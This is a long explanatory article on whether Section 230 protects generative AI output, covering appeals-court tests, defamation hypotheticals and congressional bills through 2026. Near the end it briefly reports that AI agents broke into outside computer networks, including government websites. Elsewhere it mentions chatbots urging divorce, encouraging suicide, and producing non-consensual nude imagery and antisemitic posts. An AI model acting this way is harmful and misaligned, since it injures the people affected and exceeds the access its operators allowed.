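# Political pressure on Section 230 and how courts treat generative AI

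## What Section 230 protects and why generative AI is a doubtful case

Section 230 is the US law that protects websites and other online services from most lawsuits over what other people post on them. Congress passed it in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act. If a user of a social network writes a lie about a neighbor, the neighbor can sue the user but in most cases cannot sue the network. Courts have applied the rule to bulletin boards, search engines, dating sites and social media, usually in cases where one person wrote something and a company carried it.

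Generative AI does not fit that situation well. It produces new text, images or other content in response to a prompt, and a chatbot's answer has no obvious outside author. Whether Section 230 covers such answers is unsettled. Because the question has reached the courts while politicians of both parties want to narrow or repeal the law, it is hard to tell whether judges who hesitate to apply it to AI are responding to the politics or to the wording of the statute.

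### The text and where it came from

Section 230's main rule, in 47 U.S.C. 230(c)(1), is that no "provider or user of an interactive computer service" may "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider." An interactive computer service is, roughly, any service through which multiple users reach a computer server, including Facebook, Google and Amazon. Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online (U.S. Code, 2017). Most claims for personal injury and for defamation (false statements that damage someone's reputation) arise under state law, and subsection (e)(3) bars liability under any state or local law "that is inconsistent with this section." Section 230 does not protect against some claims, including those under intellectual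 property law.

The words in Section 230 that matter most for AI are "another" and "in part." The law does not protect a company that is itself a provider of the content, and a company can be a provider even if it is only partly responsible for creating or developing it.

Congress wrote Section 230 in response to a 1995 New York decision, *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. Prodigy ran message boards that received more than 60,000 posts a day, and it deleted some posts it considered offensive. Because Prodigy moderated its boards, the court treated it as the publisher of a libelous message it had left up. CompuServe, a rival that reviewed nothing, had escaped liability in an earlier case. Together, the rulings made it safer for a service not to moderate. Congress wanted to remove that incentive and keep lawsuits from suppressing online speech.

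### How the appeals courts read it

The Supreme Court declined to interpret Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), so the working rules come from the federal appeals courts. The earliest influential reading was very broad. In April 1995 an anonymous prankster advertised T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board. The posting told buyers to call "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with it. Within days he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. Zeran sued AOL for taking the messages down too slowly. He argued that a service that has received a complaint is like a bookseller who knows a book on the shelf is libelous, and that Section 230 leaves such distributors liable.

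In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit rejected the argument. It read the statute to bar any suit over a publisher's "traditional editorial functions," including deciding whether to post, withdraw or alter content. The court reasoned that if a complaint created liability, every complaint would require a quick investigation and a legal judgment, and the safe response would always be to delete. It added that the person who wrote the message remained liable, so the victim still had someone to sue, at least in principle.

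Courts now commonly work from a three-part test that comes from the Ninth Circuit's *Barnes v. Yahoo, Inc* (2009). Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her on Yahoo with nude photographs and her work telephone number, and Yahoo had promised to remove them and had not done so. Section 230 protects a defendant, the judges held, if three things are true:

1. The defendant is a provider or user of an interactive computer service.
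2. The lawsuit seeks to hold that defendant responsible in the role of publisher or speaker.
3. The information came from another information content provider.

On the second point, the judges considered the duty behind each claim rather than its label. Barnes called Yahoo's failure to remove content negligence, but removing content is what publishers do, so that claim failed. Section 230 did not bar her claim based on Yahoo's promise, because a duty to keep a promise does not depend on being a publisher. Plaintiffs who claim that a company designed a product dangerously similarly argue that the company's duty does not depend on being a publisher. In an order amending *Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc* (2009), the court noted that the protection covers federal claims as well as state ones.

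The third part of the test is hard to apply to generative AI. The two leading cases on that part are also from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In *Carafano v. Metrosplash.com, Inc.* (2003), someone in Berlin had created a dating profile in the name of the actress Christianne Carafano, with her home address and sexually suggestive answers. The dating site had written more than fifty multiple-choice questions and their possible answers. The court still protected the site, reasoning that the user alone had selected the content and that "no profile has any content until a user actively creates it."

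Five years later, in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), the Ninth Circuit took that sentence back. The case concerned a site that matched people with spare rooms to people looking for one. Subscribers had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, choosing from menus the company had written. The site then used the answers to filter listings and emails. Housing groups argued that this broke the laws against housing discrimination. Eight of the eleven judges held that the company had no protection for the questions, the answers it required or the filtering, because it had developed all of them at least in part. The company kept its protection for what users wrote in a blank "Additional Comments" box, even though some wrote discriminatory demands.

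The majority explained the difference with what courts now call the material contribution test. A site "develops" content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Generally improving or arranging the content is not enough, and neither is offering neutral tools, meaning features that work the same way for lawful and unlawful content and leave the choice to the user. For example, an ordinary search engine does not participate in discrimination when a person types "white roommate" into it. An editor keeps the protection when correcting a user's spelling but loses it by deleting the word "not" from "did not steal the artwork", because the deletion creates the libel.

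The majority also conceded that its language in *Carafano* had been "unduly broad." It said the result there was right, but only because the user had supplied the whole falsehood without prompting or help from the site. A site can be a second provider of content that a user originated, just as a projectionist who presses the last button is not the sole producer of the film. The majority added that close cases "must be resolved in favor of immunity," because otherwise clever lawyers could overwhelm websites with litigation. The three judges in partial dissent replied that sorting and searching are the ordinary work of online services and that the new test gave companies no clear rule to follow.

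### One accusation in five forms

To see where these tests work and where they fail, suppose an anonymous forum user falsely writes that Anna Holt, a bookkeeper, stole money from a charity. Holt sues the technology company involved.

Someone searches for Holt's name, and the search engine returns a link to the forum. The search engine meets all three parts of the *Barnes* test: it is an interactive computer service, Holt's claim treats it as a publisher, and the forum user wrote the accusation. Under *Roommates.com*, an ordinary search engine does not help develop the content it finds, and under *Zeran*, it makes no difference that Holt complained and the company ignored her. Section 230 therefore protects the search engine, and Holt's claim is against the forum user.

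If the search engine also prints the forum user's sentence verbatim under the link, Section 230 still protects the search engine, because the words are still the user's. But a snippet can be damaging even when the page it comes from is not. In the leading case, the Sixth Circuit's *O'Kroley v. Fastcase, Inc* (2016), Colin O'Kroley had searched for his own name and found it next to the words "indecency with a child." The page was a list of court decisions, and his case came after an unrelated one. He sued Google for $19.2 trillion. The magistrate judge in the trial court, in a ruling excerpted in Eric Goldman's blog post *Want To Scrub Google Search Results In The US?*, found that Google's editorial acts in creating the result fell within the protection, and the Sixth Circuit agreed that Google was not liable.

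This is hard to reconcile with the example of the deleted "not." The difference may be that Google's software clipped every page by the same method, while the imagined editor changed one message. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, doubt that courts would always be so forgiving. Their example is a system that answers "What should I do during a seizure?" by quoting a medical website word for word, but from the part of the page headed "Do Not Do This," so that the harm comes from the selection of a third party's words.

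**An AI summary that distorts the page.** Many search products now retrieve several pages and have a language model write a paragraph from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose a newspaper reported that Holt had discovered the theft and turned in a colleague, and the summary states that she faced charges for it. The newspaper supplied her name, the charity and the theft, but the company's software alone introduced the false accusation. Since that accusation makes the paragraph defamatory, Holt has the better argument under the material contribution test.

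The tests give no clear answer here, because the company also has arguments for protection. The statute's definition of an interactive computer service covers providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content," and a summary is a digest in the ordinary sense. The software treats every page the same way, as a neutral tool does. In *O'Kroley*, the court protected a misleading result that came from automated editing, and under *Roommates.com*, judges should resolve close cases in the company's favor.

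The company would be in a stronger position if its summary had stayed close to what the forum user wrote. Even Eugene Volokh, a law professor who is otherwise skeptical of protection for AI output, accepts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT* that accurate summaries may be protected. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes an actual suit against Microsoft over a Bing summary that allegedly mixed facts about the plaintiff with facts about a man with a similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy.

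A user asks a chatbot what crimes Anna Holt has committed. No forum post or newspaper report accuses her of any, but the chatbot produces a detailed story of embezzlement and quotes a newspaper article that does not exist. Henderson and colleagues explain that the model predicts likely next words, and when its training data contains little about a person, it falls back on a statistical best guess. ChatGPT 3.5 falsely stated that one of them, the law professor Mark Lemley, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, possibly because he writes about trade secrets.

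Here the company needs "another" provider of the content and has trouble finding one. No author in the training data wrote the accusation, and the user only asked a question, so protection looks unlikely. If the prompt were instead "write a news story reporting that Anna Holt embezzled from a charity," the accusation would come from the user, much as the false profile in *Carafano* did, while the model would supply the detail. Courts could then treat two nearly identical stories differently because of the prompts that produced them.

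**An image altered on a user's instruction.** Finally, a user uploads a photograph of Holt and tells an image generator to show her leaving the charity's office in handcuffs. The tool resembles a neutral one because the user supplied the photograph and the defamatory idea, and it would have carried out a harmless request in the same way. But the company's system made the false part of the picture. If the picture is unlawful because it shows an arrest, the user contributed the unlawful element, but if it is unlawful because viewers take it for a real photograph, the software did. The material contribution test does not settle which description is correct, and under *Roommates.com* both user and company can be providers of the same content. The law professor Eric Goldman, quoted in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), expects that the law may end up treating model and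 user as "some kind of co-creators," a status without clear precedent.

### Whose content is a chatbot's answer?

Most of the scholars who have written on the question think that Section 230 will not cover much of what chatbots produce. The simplest version of the argument rests on the words "in part." Perault (2023), in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*, found it hard to imagine a court deciding that a model which drafts a text on request has not developed that text at least in part. Twitter, he noted, does not draft its users' tweets. He allowed for exceptions where a model only ranks search results or highlights passages in them. Perault also thought that full liability would hurt startups and free expression, and he proposed a temporary immunity for language models, so his reading of the statute went against his own policy preference. That makes it somewhat more persuasive. (He now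 heads AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.)

The best-known argument that Section 230 protects generative AI is by Jess Miers, whom Lawfare introduced in 2023 as legal advocacy counsel at the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. In Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023), she argued that a model's output consists entirely of third-party information from the web, so transforming it is no different in kind from Google making a snippet. Courts have also protected autocomplete, the feature that suggests the rest of a search query. According to the Congressional Research Service, two federal trial courts reasoned that a suggested search term shows only that other people have already connected the plaintiff's name with it.

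Volokh replies, also in *Large Libel Models?* (2023), that everyone's words come from somewhere else. If he built a defamatory post by copying each word from a different web page, he would still be its author. An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, proposes a narrower limit, under which the "remix" defense should fail when the plaintiff can prove that the falsehood existed nowhere before the chatbot's output. The *Roommates.com* majority had made a similar point years earlier, writing that protecting a site every time it uses data "initially obtained from third parties" would "eviscerate" the exception for developers. Miers herself, replying to a reader's comment on her article, said that the remix argument was not the strongest.

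Miers's strongest argument, in her view, is about the prompt. ChatGPT produces nothing until a user asks for something, so she regards the user as the original information content provider. She compared the prompt window to the blank "Additional Comments" box in *Roommates.com*. But the housing site published what its users typed, as they typed it, whereas a chatbot's reply is a different text from the prompt. Her claim that no content exists until a user acts is also very close to the sentence from *Carafano* that the court disowned in 2008. The prompt argument is stronger where the user supplies the unlawful element, as in the request for a fake news story about Holt. It gives little help to a company whose user asked an innocent question. Miers conceded that she did not know what would follow if an AI system acted without any human prompting.

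Another argument for protection is that generative AI is neutral toward content. A federal appeals court in New York held that Facebook does not develop the posts its software selects, because the software matches content to users by objective factors that apply to any content. Generative AI also uses the same process, predicting the next word, whether it produces lawful text or libel. Some scholars therefore think it could count as a neutral tool, according to the Congressional Research Service.

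Courts may not need to ask whether a model is neutral. Subsection (f)(3) refers to the "creation or development" of information, and the *Roommates.com* majority insisted that the two words are separate ways to lose protection. Its material contribution test interprets "development," and the sites in these cases handled material that somebody else had typed. If a model's sentence is something the company has created, a court can deny protection on that ground alone, however evenly the software treats all topics. The Congressional Research Service notes this possibility. Defenders of protection must therefore persuade a judge that a company creates nothing when its model writes a sentence nobody has written before, which is difficult on the ordinary meaning of "creation." Their argument is stronger the closer the output stays to an identifiable source.

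The service also points to an appeals court decision that could hurt AI companies even when every fact in an output came from someone else. In *FTC v. Accusearch*, a website sold telephone records that outside researchers had obtained. The court denied protection because the site had solicited and paid for records that were illegal to disclose. A model that combines scattered facts into something new and harmful might look similar, although an ordinary chatbot conversation has no obvious counterpart to the payment or the company's intent in *Accusearch*.

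Both camps also appeal to what Congress wanted. Volokh stresses that the 1996 bargain left the victim with someone to sue, whereas protecting an AI company for a libel that no human wrote would leave the victim with nobody. Miers answers that companies need protection to build safeguards. She warns that without it they may stop installing them, and that malicious users could bait a chatbot into unlawful replies in order to sue. Her worry about safeguards follows the logic of *Stratton Oakmont*, but the comparison is imperfect. Prodigy became liable because it moderated, whereas a company liable for its model's output is liable with or without safeguards, and so has a reason to add them.

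The 1995 problem does come back in one place. Companies make models safer partly by hiring contractors to write example answers and rate the model's replies. Henderson and colleagues point out that this makes the company look more like a speaker, while ratings from ordinary users, which are easier to manipulate, may fall under Section 230, so the safer method could carry more legal risk. They conclude that no single answer covers all generative AI. Products range from retrieval, which is likely to keep the protection, to free composition, which is not, and a company that only hosts someone else's model may be protected where the model's maker is not. For the uncertain middle, where a model paraphrases what it retrieves, they predicted that with the political branches scrutinizing the law, "courts may be less willing to extend Section 230 to doubtful cases." They offered no evidence for this,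 which is reasonable for a forecast made before courts had ruled on chatbots.

Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden, said in a comment reprinted by eDiscovery Today (2023) that when ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense." Courts give little weight to what a legislator says about a law decades after its passage, but Cox's reason, that a protected service must not have contributed to creating the content, is in the statute's text.

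Later contributions have mostly narrowed the gap between the two camps. An expert told Fortune (2025) that the protection "almost certainly" does not extend to AI-generated content, though no court had definitively settled the matter. An essay published by the James Madison Institute (2025), a free-market think tank in Florida, accepts that language models can be material contributors to unlawful speech, and so information content providers, but argues that this is true only in narrow cases. In January 2026, Miers told Reason that "we'll eventually need a new kind of immunity" designed for the mixed authorship of AI output, and that it is hard to justify liability where a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. She did not retract her reading of the 1996 law, but her call for a new immunity suggests she is less confident that the old one is enough.

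### Losing the protection is not losing the case

Without the Section 230 defense, a company is in the same position as a newspaper, and people who sue newspapers often lose. To win a defamation suit, Holt would have to prove that the output was a false statement of fact about her, that someone other than her received it, and that the company was at fault. A public figure would also have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *Carafano*, the trial judge refused the dating site Section 230 protection but still ruled for it, partly because the actress had not shown that degree of fault.

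Fault is hard to prove with AI because a model has no state of mind, and its makers usually don't know what it has written about a particular person. Henderson and colleagues count this among many obstacles to liability, along with disclaimers and the question of who created the content. They favor neither blanket immunity nor blanket liability. The First Amendment also applies. Volokh, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, argues that AI output should have as much constitutional protection as the output of the *New York Times*. That would rule out many claims but allow some over provably false accusations. The Congressional Research Service writes in *Section 230* that the First Amendment would likely give services that publish other people's speech less protection than they have now.

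Without Section 230, a company mainly loses the chance to end a suit early. With it, a company can often win a motion to dismiss, which asks the court to throw the case out at the start, even assuming that everything the plaintiff alleges is true. The Ninth Circuit regarded this as part of the law's purpose, which is to protect websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles" as well as from the final judgment. Questions of fault tend to need evidence, which takes time and money to gather. But arguing for Section 230 in a doubtful case is risky, because the court may rule that the company is the author of its model's output, and other plaintiffs would then cite that ruling. A company with a good defense on the merits may prefer not to raise the statute. In the first two chatbot defamation suits that the Congressional Research Service examined, in December 2023, neither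 defendant had raised Section 230.

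## Bills in Congress to narrow or repeal Section 230

Congress could settle whether Section 230 covers generative AI by adding one sentence to the statute, as two senators proposed in 2023. Since then, other members have proposed repealing the law, attaching conditions to it, or leaving it unchanged and creating new grounds for suing AI companies. None of these bills had become law by December 2026. Congress has narrowed Section 230 only once, in 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT.

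### Two laws that passed

The 2018 amendment followed a failed lawsuit by three young women against Backpage, a classified advertising site that traffickers had used to sell them for sex while they were minors. In *Doe v. Backpage.com* (2016), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, held that Section 230 barred their claims and suggested that the remedy was legislation. Congress responded with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which President Trump signed in April 2018.

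FOSTA added a paragraph to Section 230, (e)(5), that lists claims the section no longer limits. Victims can sue under federal trafficking law if "the conduct underlying the claim" violates the federal ban on sex trafficking. States can prosecute the same conduct, as well as conduct that would violate a new federal ban on running a website with the intent to promote prostitution. For these claims, Congress kept subsection (c)(2)(A), which protects a service's good-faith decisions to remove material it finds objectionable.

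The exception turned out to be narrow. In *Does v. Reddit* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that it applies only when the website's own conduct, not just its users', amounts to trafficking. Federal prosecutors had used the new criminal charge only once by 2021, according to the Government Accountability Office. Senators still cite FOSTA as a political example, though. In a December 2023 debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024*, Texas Republican Ted Cruz recalled that the Senate bill had 70 cosponsors, a long committee debate and only two votes against it.

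The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, leaves Section 230's text unchanged but makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated images. Since May 2026, sites that carry users' posts have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a duty the Federal Trade Commission enforces. Congress did not specify how this duty fits with Section 230, but a court would probably let the later, more specific law prevail. The removal duty falls on the site where someone posts the image, so the company whose AI generated it may have no duty under that part of the act.

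### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the only one of these bills that would have amended Section 230 to address generative AI. S. 1993, the U.S. Senate's *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (2023), is dated June 14, 2023. It defines generative AI as a system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides. It would add a paragraph similar to FOSTA's, under which nothing in Section 230 except (c)(2)(A) would limit a federal or state civil claim or criminal charge against an online service if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service.

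S. 1993 took the same form as FOSTA, but where FOSTA removed the protection for a few named offenses, S. 1993 would have removed it for every kind of claim, from defamation to consumer fraud, whenever generative AI was involved. In the case of Anna Holt, the bookkeeper from the earlier examples, the bill would have settled the hard questions against the company. The company would have lost the protection for the AI summary that distorts a newspaper report, the invented embezzlement story and the altered photograph, regardless of who supplied the idea.

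S. 1993 might also have led to the wrong result in some easy cases. Suppose the forum where a user accused Holt has a button that corrects grammar with a language model, and the user pressed it before posting. The user wrote the accusation, and under *Roommates.com* an editor who fixes spelling keeps Section 230's protection. Under S. 1993, Holt could argue that her claim "involves" generative AI and sue the forum over the user's lie. The technology industry group Chamber of Progress made this objection in *AI Bill Fails Unanimous Consent Vote in Senate* (2023), which listed autocorrect, grammar apps and photo touch-up tools among the products at risk. A judge could have avoided this result by reading "the conduct underlying the claim" as the Ninth Circuit read the same phrase in FOSTA, so that the AI would have to be part of the wrong itself. But the sponsors had not written that limit into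 the bill, and a forum would have had to litigate to get it.

The bill drew broad opposition. The groups that signed a letter to Senate leaders included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, according to Akin's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023).

On December 13, 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. He described a Bing chatbot that urged a journalist to leave his wife, and another chatbot that asked a man why he had not killed himself sooner, after which the man killed himself. He also said he had asked every technology company witness before the Judiciary Committee that year whether Section 230 covered their AI, and that "They all said no."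 Such testimony does not stop a company from raising the defense later, but its lawyers would have to explain the change.

Cruz objected that the Commerce Committee had not held a hearing on the bill, amended it or voted on it. He also opposed it on the merits, saying that investors had put more than $38 billion into American AI startups that year, more than 14 times the Chinese figure, and that he did not want to start "simply unleashing trial lawyers" on the whole industry. He agreed that Section 230 was too broad but said he would use the threat of liability in a more targeted way, above all against companies that censor. When Hawley asked why the usual approach of allowing lawsuits should not apply to AI, Cruz answered that AI was too important an area of innovation. His warning about trial lawyers makes most sense if Section 230 was already blocking some lawsuits against AI companies,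 but he did not say that it was.

One of Hawley's examples probably would not have supported a lawsuit even if the bill had passed. Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* pointed out that the journalist had pushed the Bing chatbot for a long time before it advised him to divorce, and asked what claim he could have brought. The bill would have removed a defense but created no new right to sue, so he would have needed a claim under existing state or federal law.

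S. 1993 died on January 3, 2025, when that Congress ended, according to BillTrack50's *US S1993*. In February 2024, Hawley tried the same procedure for the STOP CSAM Act, which would let victims sue platforms that knowingly host child sexual abuse material. This time a Democrat, rather than Cruz, objected, according to The Hill's *Democrat blocks request to strip tech companies of legal immunity*.

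### Sunset bills and the AI LEAD Act

In May 2024 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat, released a draft bill that would have ended Section 230 after December 31, 2025. They wanted the deadline to force technology companies to help write a replacement. A subcommittee held a hearing on the draft that month, but the full committee never voted on it.

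The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, in September 2025, would leave Section 230 in place but classify AI systems as products. It would create a federal right to sue their developers over defective design, missing warnings or broken promises about the product. Companies that deploy someone else's system could also be liable in some circumstances, and states could keep stronger protections. The bill follows the reasoning in *Barnes*, where the outcome depended on the duty behind the claim. A defendant could still raise Section 230 against a product claim, even a federal one, but would have to persuade the court that a suit over a chatbot's design is really about publishing.

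On December 17, 2025, Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), S. 3546, with nine other senators. The ten sponsors are five Republicans and five Democrats. The bill would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. It would also amend other statutes that rely on Section 230, from trademark law to the Controlled Substances Act. One substantive change would delete the rule that keeps American courts from enforcing a foreign libel judgment against an online service that Section 230 would have protected in the United States.

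The bill does not mention AI. It would repeal Section 230, which would end the dispute over whether the law protects chatbots and also remove its protection for every forum, search engine and review site.

The sponsors disagree about what should replace Section 230. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies*, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complained that companies use the law to censor conservatives, while Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, hoped the bill would protect people from misinformation. A company that removed more posts to satisfy Welch would anger Blackburn. They can agree on repeal because nobody has to write the replacement yet. Blumenthal described the bill as a demand that companies "either negotiate sensible reforms now or lose your absolute immunity forever," which suggests that some sponsors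 see the deadline as a bargaining tool and repeal as the fallback.

Narrower Senate bills would keep Section 230 but attach conditions to it. A bill from John Curtis, a Utah Republican, would deny the protection to platforms that fail a duty of care. One from Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, would remove it from companies that suppress political speech after communications with the government, and would let users sue. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, has a bipartisan bill called the Internet PACT Act. Durbin and Hawley's STOP CSAM Act has gone furthest in committee, where Judiciary approved it unanimously. After a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in March 2026, Durbin said at a rally for the sunset bill that "The dam is breaking." But Blumenthal, a sponsor of the sunset bill, told Medill News Service that he would like the Kids Online Safety Act, which leaves Section 230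 in place, to reach the floor because it had stronger bipartisan support.

### The Senate hearing of March 18, 2026

The Commerce Committee, which had received Graham's bill, held a hearing to mark the 30th anniversary of Section 230. Tech Policy Press published the full transcript (Lima-Strong, 2026). Graham's bill had two cosponsors on the committee, Blackburn and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but only Blackburn argued for it. She said she had come to support a sunset because the companies were "incapable of regulating or policing themselves."

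Cruz, by now the chairman, opposed both repeal and a sunset, although he had once called for total repeal. As he had in 2023, he argued that platforms afraid of lawsuits would censor more. He was open to changes that encourage more speech. Schatz called it "preposterous" to treat a 30-year-old statute as untouchable, and pointed out that Congress reauthorizes the aviation agency every five years even though flying changes far less than the internet. He wanted reform but did not call for repeal.

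Two of the four witnesses defended the law with reservations. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer who now teaches at Stanford, called it badly written but better than the alternatives she had seen. She pointed to copyright law, where a complaint can already make a platform liable. She said platforms receive huge numbers of false complaints from governments and business rivals, and the cheapest response is to comply. She also cited Veoh, a video site that won its lawsuits but went bankrupt in the process. Those suits were about copyright, which Section 230 does not cover, so they show how expensive litigation can be but are only indirect evidence of what would happen without the statute. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, would make the protection conditional on privacy, transparency and interoperability (letting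 users take their data and contacts to a rival service).

The other two were critics. Matthew Bergman, whose law firm sues social media companies on behalf of families, brought three sets of parents whose children had killed themselves. But he told Curtis, "I don't favor the repeal." He wanted Congress to restate the law's original purposes so that claims over addictive design could proceed. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thought Section 230 had been a mistake from the start, but he recommended treating a platform's engagement-driven ranking as the platform's own speech.

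The witnesses, at least, disagreed much less about chatbots. Carson argued that Section 230 assumes an active user and a passive host. A chatbot's user supplies a prompt, but the company designs the model, chooses its training data and sets its parameters. He concluded, "The resulting output is not third-party content." He thought this was obvious but still asked Congress to write it into law before lower courts extended the protection further than the text allows. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, shared Volokh's worry that a person harmed by an AI search result may have no one to sue. Carson answered that generative AI should fall outside Section 230 altogether. A platform that hosts a user's AI image would keep its protection for that post.

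The distinction is harder to draw when one company owns both the model and the platform. Elon Musk's companies ran both the chatbot Grok and the social network X, and Luján asked about Grok putting a person's face on a naked body. Carson said that Musk probably had some Section 230 protection for that and should not have it. When Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, asked the same question about antisemitic posts by Grok, Carson said that generative AI should not count "as speech at all" and that victims should sue over a defective product. A few minutes earlier, he had told Luján that what ChatGPT writes is the company's "own speech." Section 230 does not protect the company under either answer, but the company also loses its First Amendment defense if the output is not speech. If the output is the company's speech, the First Amendment protects much of it, as Eugene Volokh argues.

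Keller and Farid Johnson were more cautious but reached a similar conclusion on Section 230. Keller noted that output without the protection would fall under ordinary tort law, the state law of civil wrongs, which adapts to new technology more easily than a statute does. Farid Johnson told John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, that the provision does not cover material from the AI company itself. Hickenlooper had asked what would happen if Congress removed Section 230's protection for AI output, as though that protection existed. He had also spoken as though it existed when he said earlier that Section 230 "gets in the way" of using lawsuits to create safety standards. Senators who wanted the same outcome evidently had different beliefs about current law.

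No AI company testified. NetChoice, a trade group for online businesses, released a statement defending the law. The part quoted in Mollenkamp's CQ Roll Call article, *Online liability shield still a lightning rod after 30 years*, was about users' speech. Mollenkamp also noted that the committee had never marked up Graham's bill.

### From removing immunity to creating liability

Bills about chatbots moved faster than bills about Section 230. On April 30, 2026, the Judiciary Committee advanced Hawley's GUARD Act, which has 18 cosponsors from both parties, according to Roll Call (2026). It would strictly limit what chatbots may discuss with children. The Miami Herald reported that the committee vote was unanimous but that some senators had hesitations about the text. Cruz introduced a rival bill the same week. It would require family accounts for users under 13 and, according to the American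 Action Forum, a parent's consent for teenagers.

By September the subject had changed again, after AI companies disclosed that their agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into outside computer networks, including government websites. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their 2025 bill to have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems. Reason (2025) reported that developers who skipped the program would face fines of $1 million a day. According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before the election. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

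On September 29 Hawley announced a new liability bill, which he argued for at a subcommittee hearing the next day. The bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and clarify that hacking laws apply to both. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that most of the other Republicans on the panel worried more about falling behind China. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers already allow civil cases, but that hacking crimes can require proof of intent, a standard written for people. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove fault. Defamation plaintiffs also face the requirement to prove fault.

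Section 230 is nearly irrelevant to an AI agent that shuts down a hospital's computers, because the hospital's claim does not treat anyone as a publisher and no third party wrote anything. In 2023 Hawley wanted to remove a defense and rely on existing law for liability, but by 2026 he was asking Congress to create the liability by statute. In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft that similarly aimed to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic AI risks on the same day.

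A federal law that overrides state AI rules could matter as much as any of these bills, because most claims against chatbot companies rest on state law. Such a law could give those companies something like Section 230 protection without mentioning the statute. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state and local regulation of AI. Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, attacked the ban in the Congressional Record's *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025) as a blanket prohibition with no federal rules to replace the state ones. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to strike Cruz's version of it. People disagreed about how far such a ban would have reached into ordinary lawsuits. At the March 2026 hearing, Carson warned against trying again. He called Section 230 a "Meta law," one that decides who governs an industry before anyone knows what the industry will become, and said that overriding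 state AI laws would repeat the mistake.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Every pending bill, including S. 3546 and the AI LEAD Act, dies when the old Congress ends on January 3, and its sponsors must introduce it again. Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Commerce Committee, where Section 230 bills go, but he can still object to unanimous consent. Durbin, a lead sponsor of both the sunset and the AI LEAD Act, is retiring. Solender reported that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had proposed to his party's leaders that they create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House. New AI rules now look more likely, though most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. The effect on Section 230 is harder to predict, because repeal had equal numbers of sponsors from each party and both parties also have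 members who oppose it.

### What an unpassed bill means in court

Although an unpassed bill does not change anyone's rights, lawyers still cite such bills as evidence of what existing law means, and they can use S. 1993 to support opposite arguments. An AI company can argue that the official title, "To waive immunity," implies that the immunity exists, and that it remains if Congress considered the waiver and did not pass it. A plaintiff can reply that the sponsors were only confirming what the statute already meant.

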